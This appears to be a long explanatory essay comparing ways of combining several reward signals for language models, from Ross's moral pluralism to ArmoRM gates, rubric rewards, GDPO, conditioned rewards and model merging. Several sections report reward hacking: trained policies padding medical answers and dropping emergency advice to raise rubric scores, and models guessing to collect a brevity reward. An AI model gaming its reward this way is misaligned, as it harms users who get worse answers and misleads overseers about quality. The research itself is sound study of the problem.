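If correctness and confidence have separate heads, ranking the first answer above the second requires a positive weight on confidence, while ranking the third above the fourth requires a negative one. A gate that reads only the prompt can't produce this order, because the prompt is the same for all four answers and so they all get the same weights. Brown discusses a similarly structured moral case inspired by Kant, in which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious.

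A defender can answer that the heads divide the qualities wrongly. With a head for calibration, which scores whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, a weighted sum gives the right order. Keeling explains in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that philosophers who believe that reasons add reply similarly to apparent counterexamples. They say that the counterexample misidentifies the reasons, or that it uses reasons that derive from more basic ones. Schwarz also defends addition in *Is value additive?*, while acknowledging that it seems unpopular in ethics and economics.

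Keeling accepts that this reply can deal with the simpler counterexamples, but thinks a deeper problem remains. In some cases either of two factors is enough to make an act permissible, and in others both are needed. Keeling argues that an additive model that handles one of these patterns will fail on the other. This problem matters less for a reward model, which ranks answers and does not have to classify any of them as permissible.

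Brown makes a stronger claim than the defender needs. He argues that the usual counterexamples refute only a naive version of additivity, which counts overlapping parts twice. Once the parts no longer overlap, almost any ranking of whole outcomes can be written as a sum. Additivity then rules out very little, and the substantive choice is which parts to use. ArmoRM's developers chose the heads and froze them before training the gate, so the gate cannot divide the qualities differently for a confident wrong answer. Whether contributions add up therefore depends on the particular list of heads, and developers can test this by looking for reversals like the one above.

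### Considerations that change direction

Ross thought that breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when the act is right overall. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known moral particularist, denies that a consideration must always count the same way. His view is called holism about reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates it with someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for this person it is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, illegality usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour of one that protests against a law that should not exist.

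In Keeling's formal version of the additive model, a weight can be negative, and its sign shows whether a factor counts for or against an act. ArmoRM's gate has only positive weights, so it cannot turn a merit into a fault. In this respect it fits Ross's view better than Dancy's.

Developers can get around the restriction with a pair of opposed heads. Suppose one head scores detail as d, another scores brevity as 1 − d, and their weights are a and b. Together they contribute

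$$a\,d + b\,(1-d) = b + (a-b)\,d$$

With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, more detail raises the score, but it lowers the score if the gate swaps the weights on another prompt. A single head could also produce this reversal by itself, because its input includes the prompt as well as the answer, and it could learn to reward detail in a tutorial and penalise it in a condolence message.

Cullity and Holton, in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weak form of particularism on which some considerations can count for or against an act depending on the case, while others always count the same way. A developer who accepted this view could use paired heads for detail or formality, so that each could count for or against a response, and a single head for harm, which would always count against it.

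There is also a philosophical reason to limit how much can vary. Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that particularists undermine their own idea of a reason. If, as they hold, no finite set of principles captures which features give rise to reasons or how those reasons combine into a verdict, then calling something a reason no longer has a clear meaning. Similarly, if a reward model's heads could count in any direction and to any degree, nobody could tell from a head's name, such as "honesty", how that quality affects the result.

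### What an overridden duty leaves behind

Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel compunction and make it up to the other person. A merged reward does not represent this remaining obligation separately.

The outweighed principle still affects which answer gets the highest reward. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the gate weights helpfulness at 0.2 and harmlessness at 0.8. A bare refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness gets 0.80. A refusal that also suggests a safe alternative might score 0.4 and 1, for a total of 0.88. The reward is therefore higher when the model makes amends within the same answer. Making amends later in the conversation earns no credit unless the reward for that later answer depends on the earlier sacrifice.

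*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design that records the overridden reason. Its agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. One rule requires the agent to wait if someone is on the bridge, because it might push that person into the water. Another requires it to rescue anyone who is drowning. If the agent can reach a drowning person only by crossing an occupied bridge, both rules apply and the rescue takes priority. The logic, which comes from the philosopher John Horty, still marks the waiting rule as triggered but defeated. A developer could use that mark to prompt an apology or a second rescue.

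The agent learns these rules and their priorities from a "moral judge", who points out what it should have done in a particular case and why. Baum and colleagues prefer this to a moral reward partly because a reward works only if someone can quantify how good an act is. Ross takes a middle position, since he assumes that good comes in definite amounts but doubts that anyone can measure them exactly.

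Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first version and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. The agent learned to infer its obligations from feedback and acted on them, although a program with built-in rules served as the judge.

This design preserves the trace that a gate loses, but it loses some of the weighing Ross described. Once the agent has learned to put rescue before waiting, it does so whenever the two rules conflict. In Ross's example, the promise gave way because it was trivial and the accident was serious. To capture that, the agent would need separate rules for trivial and solemn promises, and for the degrees in between.

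### Can a network replace judgement?

Berker explains why pluralists such as Ross deny that a finite set of rules could settle every conflict between duties. Anyone who had such rules could combine them with the list of duties into a single master principle, which pluralists say morality lacks. A trained gate is a finite rule of this kind, because its parameters are fixed and the same prompt always produces the same weights, so the gate and the heads together form one very long principle.

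A developer can accept this and still find the gate useful. Ross's claim is about what makes acts right, while a gate only has to predict good verdicts on the prompts it is likely to receive. It might do so even if no one can state its rule, much as an experienced judge of poems may be unable to explain a ranking. But if Ross is right, no amount of training guarantees correct weights on a new kind of case. The gate also doesn't signal that a case is new, whereas Ross expected people to know that they were taking a moral risk.

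What a gate learns also depends on whose judgement it imitates. Ross wrote that the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, as observations are the data of science. He wanted theorists to compare those convictions and remove any contradictions. ArmoRM's gate instead learned from overall verdicts, many of them GPT-4's, which can depend on style as much as on duty. When those verdicts conflict, the training doesn't require anyone to work out which are mistaken.

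### Earlier systems that learned to weigh duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to teach machines to weigh duties from examples long before language models had gates. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes two of the Andersons' programs. JEREMY chose whichever action produced the most net pleasure. Critics objected that maximising pleasure does not always agree with moral intuition, and the next program, W.D., used Ross's prima facie duties instead.

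Two later systems applied the idea to health care. MedEthEx gave advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl reminded older patients to take their medication. Both used Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's principles of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. According to Dyoub and colleagues, these systems weighted each duty by its strength and favoured the action with the greatest weighted sum of duty satisfaction.

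They learned from cases by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit examples together with background knowledge. The rules defined when one action *supersedes* another, meaning that it is preferable in a given dilemma. For example, one action might supersede another if it avoids much more harm and respects the patient's autonomy almost as well. A later system, GenEth, used the same method to find principles for several other kinds of autonomous machine.

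People can read such a rule, dispute it and change one clause, which they can't do with a gate, and this difference matters to Ross's followers. The rule can also contain thresholds, so that no amount of benefit makes up for a severe loss of autonomy, whereas a weighted sum always lets enough benefit offset the loss. The method needs few examples, so it is practical to ask ethicists for the verdicts, as the Andersons did, and to discuss each one. Verdicts reached this way are closer to Ross's idea of moral data than a million quick comparisons, but relying on them leaves a small group of experts in charge of the trade-offs. Few examples also cover few situations, and the public will ask an assistant for things that no list of medical duties anticipates.

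Research on machine ethics later turned towards reinforcement learning, often with several objectives. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed work published before January 2024. They found that researchers generally compared their systems with baselines that weren't designed to behave ethically, and seldom with other researchers' ethical systems. Those experiments therefore offer little evidence about which way of weighing duties works best.

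### Two prompts and one trade-off

The worked example below, which comes from neither Ross nor Wang and colleagues, uses numbers to illustrate the earlier result that average scores are generally not Pareto-optimal when the weights vary by prompt. Together with Ross's account, it shows what a defender of gates has to believe.

Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the attainable scores on each fill a quarter of a circle with radius 1. The best point for a given pair of weights then lies in the same direction from the centre as the weights themselves:

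$$(\text{helpfulness}, \text{harmlessness}) = \frac{(w_1, w_2)}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

| Weights | Scores on prompt 1 | Scores on prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) on prompt 1, (0.2, 0.8) on prompt 2 | (0.97, 0.24) | (0.24, 0.97) | (0.61, 0.61) |
| (0.5, 0.5) on both | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The policy with varying weights is worse on both principles. At the point it chooses on prompt 1, a small increase in harmlessness would reduce helpfulness by only a quarter as much. On prompt 2, reducing harmlessness by the same amount would raise helpfulness by four times as much. Making both changes would raise average helpfulness and leave average harmlessness the same.

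This reasoning assumes that a point of harmlessness is worth the same on both prompts. A follower of Ross would deny that, since Ross writes that each duty is "more or less incumbent on me according to the circumstances of the case". Someone who misses a casual meeting and someone who abandons a dying friend may both have broken a promise completely. A head that measured only promise-keeping could give both a zero, so the difference in seriousness would have to come from the weights.

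The comparison changes if the gate's weights correctly measure how much a point is worth. Multiplying each score by its weight before averaging gives these results:

| Policy | Helpfulness, adjusted for importance | Harmlessness, adjusted for importance |
|---|---|---|
| Varying weights | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Equal weights | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Now the policy with varying weights is better on both principles. Adding the adjusted scores with equal weights on every prompt gives the same ranking, so no gate is needed. Ross's changing weights and Harsanyi's fixed ones are therefore compatible here, provided the scores reflect how much is at stake.

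ArmoRM's training does not ensure that the weights mean this. A low weight on safety may reflect only a lack of unsafe answers in the comparisons, in which case the loss in the first table could be real.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, offer a way to account for the stakes without a gate. They study agents that divide their confidence between ethical theories whose scores may have no common scale. A theory that measured value in millionths of a unit would dominate a simple weighted sum. One of their methods, variance voting, divides each theory's preferences by their typical spread over all the situations the agent meets, then combines them, weighted by the agent's confidence in each theory. Because the divisor is the same in every situation, a theory has more influence in situations where its scores differ more.

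Developers could apply the same idea to reward heads by asking annotators whether an answer fails and how serious the failure is. The annotators would then have to rate a white lie in a birthday message and a wrong dose in medical advice on the same scale. Ross thought people could make such judgements case by case, but he saw no general rule for making them.

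## Experiments that change only how principle scores are combined

Several experiments from 2026 come close to the fair test of separation described earlier, in which only the way of combining the scores changes. Most of their criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a symptom or stays under a length limit, are narrower than honesty or harmlessness, but the same aggregation rules apply. The choice of rule made a large difference in training, and plain sums of separate scores often did worst, which advocates of separate scores would not expect.

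### Higher scores and worse medical answers

For tasks with no single right answer, developers often train on rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "tells the parent when to go to hospital". A judge, usually another language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is normally a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

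Here s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In a sum like this, meeting one criterion can make up for missing another. With 30 equally weighted criteria, an answer that fails to recommend an ambulance loses a thirtieth of the reward, but gains the same amount by including a reminder to drink water.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) measured what this does to medical advice. The team trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on medical prompts with about 20 to 30 criteria each. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They tested the model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage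 is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
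| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. One policy answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one against burying the referral in verbose text.

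The team could see the incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A policy could therefore drop the main advice, add a medical term and earn a higher reward.

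### Grouping the same criteria

The team's remedy, ProRubric, sorts each list into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A response gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose a group of three equally weighted criteria is worth 30 points out of 100. A plain sum would give 10 points for each criterion met, while ProRubric gives 30 points if all three are met and none otherwise.

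ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. To separate the effects of grouping and rewriting, the team trained another policy on the same groups with the original wording. That policy recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, or about a third. Letting the judge read the original list and give one overall score recovered 10.7 points, or 38%, almost exactly as much as ProRubric.

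Several other explanations for the loss did not hold up:

- Length. The weighted sum produced answers about four times as long as the original model's. Halving the length limit made them 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed.
- The judge. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different developer, ranked eleven policies in nearly the same order. A judge from the same family as the training judge saw a loss of only 8.2 points, so a developer who relied on it would have missed most of the damage.
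- The KL penalty. With β at 0.04, the weighted sum kept appropriateness at 49.3, but the policy had hardly moved from its starting point and coverage was only 28.4.

ProRubric did better with a smaller penalty. With β at 0.01, it scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. The original model still scored higher on appropriateness than every policy in the table. When judges compared answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's policy over the original model in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the original in 80%.

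The team attributes the remaining gap to compensation between groups, because ProRubric still adds up the groups' scores. Its own results cast some doubt on this: a version with a single group, where such compensation is impossible, scored 36.9, no better than the full method. That version also gave a weaker training signal, since about two thirds of its sets of sampled answers received identical rewards. A version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, so all-or-nothing scoring does not seem essential.

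The contents of the list also matter. Adding one fixed criterion, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised the weighted sum's appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. With ProRubric, the same addition brought the score to 43.1. Some of the damage therefore came from a missing principle, which a different formula only partly made up for.

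On a separate set of general criteria, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in creative and other writing. ProRubric did better than the sum in all four subjects. In science, regrouping the original wording or scoring the list as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so rewriting the criteria made more difference there. The team has no settled explanation for why appropriateness rose in writing.

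### Explicit and implicit aggregation

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already compared a weighted sum ("explicit aggregation") with a single score from a judge that reads the whole list of criteria ("implicit aggregation"). They trained a 7B Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. For explicit aggregation, they set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Implicit aggregation did best overall. They found that fixed weighted sums give developers more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle.

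The medical test used HealthBench's overall score, which corresponds to coverage in the later study, so it could not have revealed a fall in appropriateness. In another experiment, removing the importance labels from the criteria raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, and using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. The range of criteria seems to have mattered more than their relative importance.

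These results are evidence against the separation thesis, because implicit aggregation beat a sum of separate scores without ever producing a separate score for each criterion. Switching to it doesn't only change the formula, though, because a judge who sees all the criteria together may also read the answer differently. Developers also can't see how the judge weights the criteria. Holistic and principle-by-principle verdicts often disagreed in Clifford and colleagues' comparison, so a developer who switches from one to the other is likely to change the priorities without knowing how.

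Some evidence also favours scoring criteria one at a time. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduced criteria gradually, giving the newest criterion half of the total weight and dividing the rest equally among the older ones. On HealthBench's consensus criteria, a baseline with a fixed rubric and one overall score improved on the original Qwen3-4B by 7.53%. The gradual method improved on the original model by 23.87% when the judge scored answers individually and by 25.38% when the judge compared them in pairs.

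In this study, even the fixed rubric improved results on the consensus criteria, whereas those results collapsed in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. One likely reason is that Motwani and colleagues built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so they probably covered what the test measured. The exact weights again mattered little. In creative writing, removing the extra weight on the newest criterion lowered the win rate against the original model only from 73.9% to 72.1%.

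### How normalization changes the weights

GRPO does not use rewards directly. It compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt and converts it into an advantage:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a larger advantage does so more strongly. When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before computing the advantage. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from Nvidia, showed that this discards information.

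Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the policy samples two answers. In one case the answers total 0 and 1, and in another they total 0 and 2. The second case has a clearer winner, because the better answer earned both rewards. But the standard deviation doubles along with the gap, so GRPO gives both pairs the same advantages. GDPO normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results:

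| Totals of the two answers | Add first (GRPO) | Normalize first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.7071 and +0.7071 | −0.7071 and +0.7071 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.7071 and +0.7071 | −1.4142 and +1.4142 |

A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Some differences between answers still disappear. For example, if one answer earns only the first reward and the other earns only the second, each answer's normalized scores cancel and neither answer is favored.

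GDPO preserves information, but it also changes each reward's weight by dividing the reward by its own standard deviation. The standard deviation is about 0.33 for a reward that one in eight answers earns and 0.5 for a reward that half of them earn, so a point of the rarer reward counts about one and a half times as much. Nobody chooses these weights, and they shift from prompt to prompt and as the policy improves. A better result under GDPO could therefore come from the preserved information or from the new weights.

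GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' tests. In one experiment, they trained a 1.5B Qwen model to call outside software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the right format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers averaged 80.7% and 76.3%. When they only removed the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. In a programming experiment with three rewards, the model trained with GDPO passed about as many tests as the one trained with GRPO, with fewer bugs and fewer answers over the length limit.

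### When the easier reward takes over

Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly within 4,000 tokens. Even with GDPO, a 1.5B model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. In a 7B model, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

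Their remedy is a conditioned reward, which gives credit for the easier objective only once an answer has met the harder one. Here an answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The following results are for the 7B model on AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
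| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary reward, both methods made answers shorter but less accurate. Only GDPO with the conditioned reward produced answers that were both shorter and more accurate than the original model's. Conditioning also made the weights more useful, since lowering the weight on length steadily increased the number of long answers.

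*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) explains why training tends to favour the easier reward. Suppose a model can either guess or reason. Guesses are always short but right only 10% of the time, while reasoned answers are right 91% of the time but short only 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity are worth one point each, guessing earns 1.10 on average and reasoning earns 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that in a simple mathematical model of this kind, GRPO's average update leads to guessing whatever the starting policy. The proof covers every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives some credit for meeting only one.

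So far this looks like a poor choice of weights. In the example, putting 53% of the weight on correctness would be enough to make reasoning the better option. GRPO can cancel that choice, however. Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a hard problem, all of them wrong and four of them short. The only difference in reward is the credit for brevity. After division by the standard deviation, the short answers get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.1. On hard prompts the weight has no effect, and the policy learns to guess. (GDPO applies its weights after normalizing within each group, so this does not explain why small changes in weight did so little there.)

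Li and colleagues trained Qwen models with one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for answers under 200 tokens. A 4B model trained on correctness alone solved 63.4% of problems in at least one of four attempts. Training on the sum of the two rewards reduced this to 22.0%, with answers that averaged nine tokens and contained little more than a guess. The rate was 21.3% when correctness had 90% of the weight, and 21.7% when the rewards were normalized separately with a method closely related to GDPO.

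Requiring both conditions did no better, at 21.9%. This may seem to conflict with ProRubric, where criteria that had to hold together helped. The difference becomes clear from what each rule gives the four kinds of answer:

| Answer | Average of the rewards | Both required | Conditioned on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
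| Correct and short | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original model almost never produced answers that were both correct and short. If the reward requires both, a correct long answer scores no higher than a wrong one, so a lucky guess becomes the easiest way to get any reward. The last column shows Trust-Anchored Gating, the method Li and colleagues propose, which still rewards correctness by itself. At their setting, its reward is half of Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward. The model trained with it solved 58.1% of problems, with answers 44% shorter than those from training on correctness alone.

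With a conditioned reward, developers choose which principle comes first instead of choosing weights. Li and colleagues automate this choice. They train briefly on each reward alone and prioritise the one that changes the policy least, because a shortcut usually requires a large change in behaviour. This selected correctness in every experiment, although they warn that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. Conditioning also requires one principle to be primary. Correctness clearly matters more than brevity, but developers may not want to withhold all credit for harmlessness when an answer is unhelpful, or for helpfulness when it is harmful.

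### Equal weights and unequal influence

Even without GRPO, two criteria with equal weights can have very different effects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score according to how confident they are that an answer meets it. It defines a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. If a judge is much more confident about spelling than about honesty, spelling will count for more even when the weights are equal.

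With the 7B Mistral model as judge, the gains had a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9. Fan and colleagues then used the correct labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. The share of answer groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%.

This is because rescaling also enlarges errors. Suppose two criteria have gains of 20 and 4, and the judge's scores for each are typically off by 3. After division by the gains, the typical errors are 0.15 and 0.75, so the criterion the judge assesses less reliably now adds more noise. Unequal gains therefore help somewhat by giving less influence to criteria the judge can barely assess, though those criteria may still be important. Weights supplied by the dataset's designers were not dependable either, and lowered this measure of accuracy in four of ten settings.

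Fan and colleagues' alternative keeps the gains unequal and limits extreme scores. For each group of answers, it finds a typical low and a typical high score and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end, so one extreme score can no longer outweigh several moderate ones.

### Why judging and training give different results

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) seems to contradict the idea that aggregation is important. The study kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts the same and combined the verdicts in four ways. It averaged all the criteria directly or branch by branch in a tree, using two kinds of weights for each. Accuracy at picking the better of two existing answers ranged from 72.2% to 73.2% with one judge and from 71.3% to 73.3% with another.

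All four methods are forms of weighted averaging, so the study doesn't show how well a rule that requires every principle to hold, or a conditioned reward, would do. But a more general reason for the difference is that in most pairs of existing answers, the better one is better in several ways, so any sensible rule will choose it. Rules disagree about unusual answers, such as one that meets many minor criteria and misses the main one. If 5 of 100 test pairs contain such an answer, two rules that agree on all the others can differ in accuracy by at most five points.

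Training makes unusual answers common if they score well, because the policy tries many answers and learns to repeat the high-scoring ones. If padding is the easiest way to raise a summed score, the policy will soon pad nearly every answer, and will then mostly produce answers on which the combination rules disagree. Training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure.

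Fan and colleagues measured how limiting extreme scores affects both a judge's accuracy and a policy trained with that judge. The limit raised the judge's pairwise accuracy from 96.9% to 97.0% on one dataset and from 93.4% to 94.0% on another. When they later trained a policy with the same judge, the limit raised the policy's score on WritingBench, a test of writing quality, from 45.8 to 52.2. The policy scored 43.3 before training, so the limit more than tripled the gain from training even though it barely changed the judge's accuracy.

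*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a looser comparison, in which the team also trained a model to imitate answers that each had the highest rubric score among six candidates. That model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the original. Some of the improvement may have come from whoever wrote the answers. Still, using rubric scores to choose among six finished answers did not cause the collapse that followed when a policy was trained to maximize those scores. Developers who want to compare aggregation rules without training a policy for each could use edited answers like the team's 300 clinical cases, which include the padding and omissions that a policy is likely to learn.

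## Experiments that merge models trained on separate rewards

In the rubric and GRPO experiments, developers had to choose how to combine the scores before training, and they had to retrain to change that choice. Merging methods avoid this by training a separate model on each reward and combining the models afterwards. Researchers mostly judge these methods by how closely the merged models match policies trained directly on a weighted sum of the rewards, which limits what a good result can show.

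### One training run for each set of weights

In the direct method, a developer picks a weight for each reward (a preference vector), adds up the weighted rewards and trains a policy on the total. Each new vector needs its own training run. A developer who doesn't know which weights users will want can train a policy for each vector in a grid and later pick the one that scores best under a user's weights. The vectors in the grid have to be closely spaced, because a small change in the weights can lead to a very different policy.

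A grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 11 vectors for two principles, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured training time for helpfulness and harmlessness with Llama 2 7B. Training a model for each of the 11 vectors took 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor, while training one model per reward took 18.53 hours. At that rate, the full grid for five principles would take over 9,000 hours, and one model per principle would take about 46.

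### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues proposed the best-known merging method, rewarded soups, which has three steps:

1. Make a copy of one pretrained model for each reward and train each copy on its own reward, with the same settings. The results are the experts.
2. Average the experts' parameters in proportions that sum to one. In a 70/30 merge, every number in the new network is 0.7 times the first expert's number plus 0.3 times the second's.
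3. Try several proportions on held-out prompts and keep the merge that best suits the user. If the user's weights are known, they can serve as the proportions.

The merged model is no larger than one expert, so it costs no more to run. But a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its parameters, and there is no general reason why averaging two networks should produce a sensible compromise. Rame and colleagues therefore rely on two working hypotheses. The first, linear mode connectivity, holds that for every reward k and all proportions λ,

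$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

where θᵢ stands for the parameters of expert i. If one expert averages 0.9 for helpfulness and the other 0.1, an even merge should average at least 0.5. According to the second hypothesis, the merges cover the whole Pareto front as the proportions vary.

The second hypothesis is that merging reaches every point of the Pareto front. This implies a lemma that if a user's reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, some merge is the best policy for that user, because the best policy for such a user lies on the front.

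Rame and colleagues prove versions of the hypotheses only for simplified rewards that are quadratic in the parameters. Each reward is then a hill with its own expert at the top. If every hill is equally steep in all directions, the best policy for any weights is one of the merges, though the right proportions depend on the steepness of the hills as well as on the weights. If the hills have different shapes, merging can miss the best policy. The bound on the resulting loss depends on the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction. With equal weights and experts that lead by the same margin on their own rewards, the loss is at most 2.8% of that margin for a ratio of 2, and 17% for a ratio of 10. Real rewards are approximately quadratic only in a small region, so the result also depends on the experts staying close together.

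### Results on summaries

To test the hypotheses, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to write summaries with two reward models, one for completeness and one for factuality. They compared the merged models (rewarded soups) with repeated training on weighted sums of the rewards, keeping everything else the same. They scored each front by the area between it and an ideal point, a form of hypervolume in which lower is better. On news articles, rewarded soups scored 0.367 and repeated training 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186.

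This comes close to the fair test of the separation and postponement theses, because the methods differ only in when they do the combining. Merging was 8% worse on one dataset and 1% better on the other, and the fronts had much the same shape. That favours the postponement thesis, although similar hypervolumes don't prove that the same weights lead to the same policy. An image-captioning experiment checked this more directly and found that, for two measures of caption quality, merging the models in proportion to the user's weights gave close to the best result available.

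The match was worse when rewards conflicted. In captioning, training on the METEOR metric lowered the other scores, and repeated training did better than merging when METEOR was one of the rewards. In image generation, merging did better than direct training with two similar aesthetic rewards, but it did worse after the team added an unsafe-image detection reward that conflicted with image quality. Rame and colleagues suggest that opposed rewards push the experts further apart. If so, merging is least reliable for pairs such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where users most need a choice of trade-offs.

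### Mixing predictions

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine the experts' predictions and leave their parameters alone. Their rule follows from the optimum under a KL penalty. An expert that has fully learned its reward gives each response y the log-probability

$$\log \pi_i(y) = \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y) + \frac{R_i(y)}{\beta} - c_i$$

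where the constant cᵢ makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiply each expert's equation by its weight and add them up. The weights sum to one, so the starting model appears exactly once:

$$\sum_i w_i \log \pi_i(y) = \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i R_i(y) - c$$

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the log-probability under a policy trained on the weighted sum of the rewards. Averaging the experts in log space therefore gives exactly the same policy as direct training on that sum, if all the experts started from the same model, used the same β and reached their optimum.

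The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows how this differs from averaging the probabilities themselves. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives the three answers equally often, the helpfulness expert gives A 98.9% of the time and the harmlessness expert gives C 98.9% of the time.

| Way of combining, equal weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 49% | 1% | 49% |
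| Average in log space | 38% | 23% | 38% |
| Direct training on the weighted sum | 38% | 23% | 38% |

The derivation is about whole responses, and nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible response. Shi and colleagues apply the rule to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and always take the token with the highest mixed score. The exact probability of a next token s contains a second factor:

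$$P(s) \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i(s)^{w_i} \;\times\; \sum_{\text{rest}} \prod_i \pi_i(\text{rest} \mid s)^{w_i}$$

The sum over all continuations equals 1 if the experts agree about what comes after s, and it shrinks as they disagree more. The token-by-token version leaves out this sum, so it gives too much probability to openings that the experts would continue in opposite ways.

Suppose both experts open with "Yes" 60% of the time and "It depends" 40% of the time. After "It depends", they agree completely. After "Yes", one gives full instructions 99% of the time and the other gives a warning 99% of the time. With equal weights, the exact mixture opens with "Yes" only 23% of the time, but the token-by-token rule picks "Yes" because both experts favor it as the opening. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower quality.

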